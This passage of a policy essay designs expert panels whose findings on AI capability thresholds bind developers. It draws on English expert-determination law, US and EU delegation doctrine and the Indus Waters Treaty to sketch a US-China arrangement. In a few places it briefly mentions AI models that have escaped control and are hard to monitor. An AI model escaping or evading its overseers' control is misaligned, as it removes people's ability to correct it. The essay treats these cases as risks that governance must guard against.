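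The developer's best objection is that a lead lost to delay cannot be restored. Anthropic recently postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling such a delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead, and a 60-day delay about two-thirds. The rival that benefits may also be less careful. Amodei adds that democracies must not allow authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

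Losing a lead raises the cost of a wrong restriction, but that cost is still less than the cost of a wrong clearance. If the lost lead brought the cost of delay in the example to $5 billion, the cut-off for a standstill would rise from 2 to about 14 per cent. A panel would then freeze fewer releases, but still some that were probably safe. Anthropic's own delay suggests that a company can survive one of this length. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the American lead over foreign competitors is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The objection is strongest when only some companies have agreed to use a panel, because the others can overtake them during a standstill.

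Contracts can reduce the unfairness. A developer could ask for a ruling before it finishes its other release work, so that the wait overlaps with that work. When English courts grant a temporary injunction, the applicant normally has to promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves unjustified, although courts often excuse public authorities enforcing the law. A commercial counterparty that asks for a standstill could make the same promise, up to a fixed limit. Regulators, evaluators and whistleblowers should not have to, since few of them would make a request if a mistake might cost them millions.

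### What should the panel publish?

The panel should produce a public ruling and a confidential annex. The public ruling would give the exact question, the answer, the estimated probability that the model crosses the threshold, the level of assurance and the main reasons. It would also record any access the developer refused and any objections the panel rejected. The annex would contain the detailed results and methods and go to the parties, the regulator and any later panel on the same model.

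Some secrecy is unavoidable. A list of the prompts that led a model to explain how to make a pathogen would itself be dangerous, and Anthropic notes that information about computing power and training can be commercially sensitive. But the developer should not be the one to decide what to remove, as Anthropic was with METR's report. Khan argues that someone has to rule on contested redactions, and that a regulator should hold an unredacted copy. The developer could object to passages in the draft, and a referee from the appointing body would decide within two days. Nobody should be able to redact the answer, the probability or the expiry date.

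Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary of an audit if the auditor confirmed that the summary was fair. A panel whose rulings are binding should write its own summary, because a company's can be true and still leave out how close the result was, as Anthropic's public report did in August.

A draft ruling is also valuable to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and anyone who learned early that its next release faced months of restrictions could profit by selling the shares. The draft should go only to the few people who need to check it, and the panel should publish the final ruling to everyone at once, outside trading hours.

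### Expiry and renewal

The panel has to state in its ruling which changes to the model or its tools end a clearance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in capability should count. The panel can avoid some of that argument by listing events that end the clearance, including any internal score above the highest one the panel saw. A clearance should also expire after six months even if the model has not changed, because users will have found better ways to draw out its abilities.

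The developer should tell the panel about changes in advance. For a small update, one panel member and an evaluator could repeat the decisive tests within ten days. They should compare the new version with the last one that received a full review, not with the last update. Suppose a full review is required only when a model's success rate rises by more than five percentage points. If each update were compared only with the one before it, a developer could make five updates of four points each and gain 20 points without a full review. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluation, so that developers can keep releasing improvements.

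A finding that a model has crossed a threshold does not expire, so the developer should be able to request a new determination when it has significant new evidence, such as a laboratory study showing that the model gives novices little help.

### Can anyone sue the experts?

Under English law, an expert who makes a careless decision may have to pay damages. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), architects had certified payments for defective building work, and the builder became insolvent before the owner could recover the money. The architects argued that their duty to act fairly between owner and builder gave them the immunity of an arbitrator. The House of Lords disagreed because the architects had not been resolving a dispute in a judicial way.

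The House of Lords extended this reasoning to valuers in *Arenson v Casson* (1975). A man had to sell his shares in a family company to his uncle at a price set by the company's auditors, who valued them at about £4,900. Within months the company went public at a price that implied the shares were worth about six times as much. The judges held that the auditors had no general immunity and that he could sue them for negligence. The valuation could therefore bind him even if he could recover his loss from the auditors.

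An AI panel would risk far larger claims. A developer could blame it for billions in lost sales, and members of the public might sue if a model it had cleared caused a disaster. Developers could sue more easily, because they would know their losses at once and could afford lawyers. The victims of a wrong clearance might be unknown for years and might struggle to prove that the panel owed them a duty. Fear of being sued would therefore push experts towards clearing models. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors, who have much less money than developers, may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check.

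Panel members should have the same immunity as arbitrators and statutory adjudicators, who are protected unless they act in bad faith. Only legislation could give them full immunity, but a contract can stop the developer and its counterparty from suing them for ordinary mistakes if the court considers the term reasonable. A contract cannot bind outsiders, however, and English law does not let a business use one to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. For those claims, the members need an indemnity, which is a promise that someone else will pay. The common industry fund or an insurer should provide it, because a developer that controlled the indemnity could threaten to dispute it after an unwelcome ruling.

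The main argument against immunity is that people take more care when they can be sued. Immune panel members would have to be kept careful by the risk of removal from the roster and of public criticism of their reasons. Victims would also lose a possible source of compensation, which is tolerable only if the developer remains liable. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay.

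Evaluators who run the tests need slightly different protection from panel members. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for evaluators who follow established practice and handle sensitive information responsibly, which would also stop a developer from suspending their accounts in retaliation. Those conditions suit evaluators because they can follow a written protocol. Panel members should lose immunity only for bad faith, because a developer that lost could otherwise sue them over whether they had met every condition.

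## Can a law or a treaty make the experts' ruling binding?

A contract gives experts power over a developer because the developer agreed to accept their answer. If a law forces developers to use the process, the experts hold public power, so constitutional rules limit who may hold it and courts check how they use it. A treaty also rests on consent, but no higher authority can make a government comply if it later ignores the ruling.

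Britain has already imposed private decision-makers on the construction industry. Under the 1996 Act, either party to a construction contract can force the other into adjudication. Parliament could do this because Britain has no codified constitution restricting such delegation, and the scheme is easier to defend because a court can later decide the dispute afresh. American and European law restricts such delegation more strictly.

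### Why Congress needs an agency to agree

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers, with the agreement of most miners, could set working hours for the entire industry. Smaller companies would have had to obey their competitors. Congress then passed a law that let producers recommend minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

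The U.S. Supreme Court relied on both cases in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the levy, which was 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022. Opponents argued that the FCC had given its power away. Six of the nine justices disagreed, because the FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The FCC also has 14 days after publishing the levy to change it before it counts as approved.

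An AI panel would not have the coal producers' conflict of interest, so a court might let Congress make the panel's findings binding, especially if the panel decided only facts. But Congress should not count on that. According to the official summary of the 2025 decision, a law is invalid if it allows non-governmental bodies to govern. A panel that could stop a release without anyone in government agreeing would come close to governing.

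A purely formal check by an agency may not be enough either. In 2020 Congress authorised a private body to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, and the Federal Trade Commission could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022. Congress responded about six weeks later by letting the commission change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law.

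Making the panel members government officials creates a different problem, because the Constitution limits who can appoint them. Only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint officials with significant power, and officials whose decisions nobody can reverse generally need Senate confirmation. A 2008 law let an outside arbitrator set performance standards for passenger trains if Amtrak and its regulator could not agree, and an appeals court held in 2016 that the law violated these limits. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found a similar defect in the powers of patent judges and fixed it by letting the head of the patent office review their decisions. Congress therefore could not ask academies of science to appoint a panel whose rulings were final, but it could let them choose experts whose findings an agency could reject.

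### A finding that the agency has to answer

The safest American design is for the panel to find the facts and for an agency to adopt or reject its finding. It could work as follows:

1. Congress defines the capability threshold, or tells the agency to define it, and specifies the duties that follow from a crossing.
2. A stated test result, or a request that passes the filter, starts a 60-day standstill. The statute itself imposes the standstill, as American merger law imposes a waiting period on large takeovers, so no private person has to order it.
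3. After hearing the developer, the panel sends the agency a reasoned finding.
4. The agency has 14 days to adopt the finding or reject it. If it rejects the finding, it must answer the panel's main reasons with evidence of similar quality. If it does nothing, the finding counts as adopted.
5. The developer may challenge the agency's decision in court, but any restrictions remain in force unless the court suspends them.

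The rule on silence resembles the FCC's 14-day period. Without it, an agency under political pressure could block a finding by never responding. The design still carries some legal risk. The FCC controlled its private adviser's board and budget as well as its figures, and an AI panel ought to be more independent. The agency's unrestricted power to reject a finding should make up for its weaker control over the members, but the 2025 decision does not guarantee that courts would agree.

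American air pollution law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to give reasons when it proposes an air quality standard that differs from its scientific committee's recommendation. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. An appeals court found the explanation inadequate in 2009, and the EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. This requirement had an effect, but the old limit stayed in force for six years. An AI statute should therefore apply the panel's finding while a court considers whether the agency's rejection of it was lawful. A court might object that this gives the panel too much power. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the temporary restriction into the statute and capping its length.

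### How closely would American courts check?

American judges defer to agencies much more on science than on law. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no significant radiation. Environmental groups objected that nobody had yet built such a site. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption because the commission had considered the uncertainties and explained why it could proceed despite them. The Court said judges should generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

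An agency that adopted a panel's estimate of a new model's abilities would have a strong claim to the same treatment, provided it was candid about the uncertainty. If it rejected the estimate, its decision would be easier to challenge, since the challenger could use the panel's report as evidence. The panel would therefore have considerable influence even though its finding does not bind the agency.

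Until 2024, judges also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. If Congress used the word "novice" without defining it, a court would now decide what the word means. It would still defer to the agency on how much a model helps a novice, much as Lord Justice Hoffmann's approach in *Mercury* would leave that question to a panel. Congress can also expressly give the agency the power to define a term, in which case judges check mainly that the definition is reasoned and within the limits Congress set.

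A developer is also entitled to due process, which generally means notice, a chance to respond and an unbiased decision-maker. If the danger is urgent, the full hearing can come after the restriction. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of a bank president who was under indictment, even though he might have had to wait 90 days for a decision after requesting a hearing. A 60-day standstill is shorter than that. But a developer could lose far more from a delayed release than Mallen lost from his suspension, and a court might want the developer to have an early chance to show that the request that triggered the standstill was baseless.

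Public law is less useful to people whom a wrongly cleared model might harm. A federal court will hear them only if they can show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, which is hard before anyone has misused the model. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts also usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Congress could avoid both obstacles by creating a public advocate with the right to ask for a second panel before a clearance takes effect.

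### Europe's limits on delegation

The European Union's rule on delegating powers comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy.

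The court took a more relaxed view in 2014, when Britain challenged the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The judges upheld the power because EU legislation set precise conditions for its use and because the regulator was a public body created by the EU legislature.

On this reasoning, the EU could probably let a public panel decide whether a model had completed a specified cyberattack under specified conditions. Letting the panel decide whether a model poses "systemic risk" would be harder to defend, because that involves a choice about how much danger is acceptable. The EU AI Act avoids the problem because the scientific panel only advises and the Commission decides.

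European courts also impose a version of the duty to answer experts. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed, over fears that it would make human infections harder to treat. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. When Pfizer sued, the Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. It held that the institutions could depart from the committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard. An AI law could apply that test to the Commission, so that it could not clear or restrict a model against the panel's finding for purely political reasons.

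When an EU authority makes a complex technical judgement, the courts ask whether it committed a "manifest error of assessment". English expert clauses use a similar term, but the test is different.

| | Manifest error in an English contract | Manifest error of assessment in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | If the parties included it | To complex assessments by public authorities, whether or not anyone agreed |
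| What must the challenger show? | A mistake so obvious that there can be no difference of opinion about it | That the evidence cannot support the authority's conclusion |
| What does the court examine? | Mainly the ruling and the documents it refers to | Whether the evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete |
| What else can the challenger argue? | A few grounds, such as fraud or departure from instructions | Also errors of law, inadequate reasons and an unfair procedure |
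| What happens if the challenge succeeds? | The court may correct the result or leave the parties without one | The court annuls the decision, and the authority must reconsider |

Suppose the decision-maker clears a model after ten attempts at a cyberattack and overlooks a more thorough test in its own file. Under an English contract, the clearance might stand if other specialists could defend relying on the ten attempts. An EU court could annul it because the authority had not considered all the relevant evidence. The Court of Justice set out this stricter approach in 2005, in a merger dispute involving the packaging company Tetra Laval.

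One major advantage of EU law for a safety regime is that suing does not suspend the decision. A developer has to comply while the case is pending, unless a judge grants temporary relief. EU cases often take more than a year, so most of the argument has to take place in front of the panel.

### Should an agency simply decide for itself?

If an agency has to adopt the finding anyway, a legislature could save time by leaving out the panel.

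| | Panel that makes a finding | Agency that decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can choose specialists for each case | Builds up experience, but competes with AI companies for staff |
| Accountability | Has to give reasons, but voters cannot remove the members | Answers to elected politicians |
| Capture | Members may want work from AI companies | Politicians can apply pressure, and officials may want industry jobs |
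| Speed | About 60 days | A day in an emergency, but often years for a formal rule |

The best reason to keep the panel is its expertise. Few agencies could employ 60 AI specialists as well as the biologists and security researchers they might need for one case. A panel also has time to consider trends before a model becomes controversial. The European Commission reports that its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

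The public should be able to blame someone for a decision that stops a valuable product or lets a dangerous one through, which is a reason to give the agency the final say. Ministers can use a panel as an excuse to avoid that blame, but the excuse is less convincing if the agency must sign its adoption or rejection of each finding.

Both the expert panel and the agency can be captured, but if the panel makes the finding and the agency makes the final decision, someone would have to influence both or get the agency to overrule its experts publicly. A government can still replace the experts. The EPA dismissed every member of its scientific committee on air quality in 2021, under President Biden, and again in 2025, under President Trump. Panel members therefore need fixed terms and an appointing body outside the government, which American law allows more easily if they only make findings.

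An agency should decide alone only in an emergency. It could restrict a model for, say, 14 days on the evidence it had. The order would then lapse unless a panel had opened a case and provisionally found that the model had crossed a threshold. That would be fast enough for most emergencies.

### How an expert settled a dispute between India and Pakistan

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, between the rival states of India and Pakistan, already uses a neutral expert. It gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan the three western ones. The western rivers flow through India first, and India may build hydroelectric plants on them if the designs meet technical limits. Pakistan worries that a badly designed dam would let India hold back water or release it at a harmful time.

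The World Bank (2018), which helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, describes three levels of disagreement. A commission with one member from each country handles "questions", a neutral expert decides "differences", and a court of arbitration hears "disputes". The Bank names the expert when a country asks, and pays the expert with money from both countries, but has no say in the decision. The expert decides whether they have the authority to rule on a matter, must give each side an adequate hearing, and issues a binding ruling.

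Pakistan first used the procedure in January 2005, over India's 450-megawatt Baglihar plant on the Chenab river. The Bank consulted both governments and appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss professor of civil engineering, in May. He met with the parties five times, visited the site, inspected a hydraulic model of the dam, and in February 2007 ruled on four points, which Water Power Magazine lists.

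| Disputed feature | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pondage, the water stored to vary the plant's output | 37.5 million m³ | 6.22 million m³ | 32.56 million m³ |
| Freeboard, the margin between the highest water level and the top of the dam | 4.5 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Height of the intakes that feed the turbines | 818 m above sea level | 7 m higher | 3 m higher |
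| Spillway, which lets out floodwater | Gates, some of them low in the dam | No gates, or gates near the surface | India's design complies |

Both governments claimed victory. Pakistan's water minister pointed out that Lafitte had required changes on three of the four points. But on pondage, Lafitte moved only about 16 per cent of the way from India's figure to Pakistan's, and he let India keep the low gates that worried Pakistan most. The Indian government, in its embassy's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007), dismissed the three changes as the product of calculations rather than basic principles.

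Lafitte could settle these points because the treaty gave him criteria, both sides had submitted figures, and he could compare the spillway with a database of about 13,000 dams. No likely answer would have hurt either country enough to make it abandon the treaty. India had offered to reduce the freeboard before he started.

Lafitte's ruling on the gates depended on how he interpreted the treaty's references to "satisfactory" construction and "customary and accepted practice of design". He read these phrases in the light of current technology, not that of 1960, and so accepted low gates as a way to clear the sediment that fills Himalayan reservoirs. India expected this reasoning to influence every later case. But in a dispute over another plant in 2013, a court of arbitration ruled that India generally could not draw reservoirs down to flush out sediment, and it treated Lafitte's determination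 as binding only for Baglihar. An expert can therefore settle one dam's design without resolving the underlying disagreement over the treaty.

### Two judges for one dispute

That disagreement arose again over two more Indian plants, the 330-megawatt Kishenganga and the 850-megawatt Ratle. In 2016 India asked the World Bank for a neutral expert, while Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration. The treaty gave the Bank no power to decide which should go first. In December 2016 the Bank paused both requests to let the countries negotiate. India inaugurated Kishenganga in 2018, and the Bank resumed both requests in March 2022 after the talks failed.

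In October 2022 the Bank appointed Michel Lino as the neutral expert and Sean Murphy as chairman of the court, leaving each to determine his own jurisdiction. India took part in the expert's proceedings but rejected the court as illegally constituted. The two cases overlap considerably. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, the body in The Hague that administers both, announced in *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) that the court had ruled in May on how to calculate pondage, which Lino also has to consider. According to another of its summaries, a neutral expert's decision on a matter outside the expert's competence is not binding. Whichever country loses before Lino may therefore argue that he decided a question that belonged to the court.

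Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* concludes that a treaty offering both expert determination and arbitration should specify which goes first and how each ruling affects the other. An AI treaty could give lawyers 30 days to settle questions about what a threshold means. The experts would start testing immediately and then apply the lawyers' answer. If the lawyers missed the deadline, the experts would give a result for each plausible meaning.

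Lino also lacked the power to stop construction. In February 2025 Pakistan asked him to seek India's promise not to pour concrete for Ratle's spillway until 30 days after his second site visit. India objected that this would amount to an interim order, which the treaty did not authorise. Lino agreed in April that he could not require the promise, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). He warned that India might have to modify finished work if his final decision went against it.

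Pakistan later asked for an early ruling on parts of the Ratle design. A letter from December 2025, published in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* (2025), records its fear that undoing the concrete would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible". On India's schedule, workers would finish the disputed low spillway on 31 January 2027, and Lino expected at the time to issue his final decision around 29 January. He still refused to rule early because the parts of the design depended on one another, and a hasty partial ruling might overlook something. This was a defensible engineering judgement, but it would have been much less risky if he had also been able to order a pause in construction.

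### What happened when India walked away

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist destination in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. India announced that it was placing the treaty "in abeyance", and in May and June it asked Lino to suspend the case, which India itself had brought. He refused, because a party could otherwise stop and restart the proceedings whenever it liked. India then stopped participating.

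Lino carried on without India. He heard Pakistan in Vienna for a week in November 2025, sent India the transcript and said it could return at any time. He had a reasonable amount of evidence because India had already filed its main written case and he had visited both plants in 2024. But India stopped sending updates on construction, and Lino decided to do without another site visit or a second round of written arguments.

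On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration ruled unanimously that India had no right to suspend the treaty. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the judges held that even proven support for terrorism would not breach this treaty, which concerns only the use of the rivers. They also protected Lino's proceedings, which he could not do himself, by barring India from concreting Ratle's dam wall or power intake above certain levels until 90 days after he rules.

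India immediately rejected the decision. Its foreign ministry said the court's pronouncements would "have no effect" on India's projects, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). India had not left the treaty entirely. In July, Business Today's *Indus Waters Treaty won't operate in current form* (2026) reported that India was not actively considering withdrawal but reserved the right to terminate the treaty.

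Lino's decision is now due by July 2027, more than four and a half years after his appointment, whereas Lafitte took 21 months. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* lists three revisions to Lino's timetable in 2026 alone. His ruling will have legal force whether or not India returns, but it cannot make India remove any concrete. It may still help Pakistan gain diplomatic support or provide a basis for a later settlement.

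So far, geography has protected Pakistan more than the court has. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs, which take years to build. An AI treaty would have no such protection, because a government that suspended it could let a company publish a dangerous model's weights the same day.

### What the United States and China could agree on

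In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes the channel, which he describes as a hotline, but in his brief account he doesn't mention a shared capability threshold or anyone to judge whether a model has reached one. Neither arrangement needs such a judge, since one government can warn the other that a model has escaped control even if they disagree about how capable it is. If they later promised to delay models above a certain level, each would want to know who decides that the other's model has reached it.

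A neutral expert could help if both governments wanted the agreement to survive but disagreed about a result, as India and Pakistan did over Baglihar. The United States and China would each gain something from the other's restraint, because a dangerous model from either country could harm people in both. India, by contrast, is upstream of Pakistan on the disputed rivers and has less to fear from dams there. But each AI power may think a short lead is worth more than the agreement, and a ruling that took away one side's lead would test the treaty far more severely than the Baglihar ruling that an intake be raised by three metres.

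Experts would find it harder to get access to an unreleased model than to a dam. Lino's visit to Ratle did not risk teaching him how to build a better power plant, but experts who examine a model might learn secrets with military value. Neither government is likely to let a panel of foreigners take a copy. The experts could instead bring an agreed test to a secure site in the developer's country, watch local staff run it and leave with only the score and a sealed record. They would still need to verify that they were testing the company's best model, which may require the hardware checks that Brundage and colleagues did not expect to be feasible until late 2027 at the earliest.

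Both sides would also have to accept the appointing body. The World Bank was acceptable in 1960 because it had brokered the treaty. In an AI treaty, each government could approve a list of scientists from other countries before any dispute arose, and an outside secretariat could draw at random from the names on both lists.

The treaty should require companies to deposit test records and model fingerprints with the secretariat regularly, so that a panel would have evidence even if a government stopped cooperating. It should also let the panel order a short standstill, and state that disputes over trade or territory do not suspend the treaty's duties. India's example suggests that a government may ignore such a clause, so the treaty needs consequences that the other side can apply alone. For instance, if one government refused a test that the panel had ordered, the other could suspend the matching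 limit on its own developers after 30 days. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would leave both countries with less protection.

A smaller agreement would be easier to start with. The two governments could ask a joint panel to decide whether a released model had crossed one cyber threshold, using a test that both had approved. No one would have to reveal an unreleased model. Either government can test a model that the other country's companies sell openly, and many leading Chinese models have published weights. If a government rejected the panel's answer, scientists elsewhere could repeat the test on any model whose weights were public.
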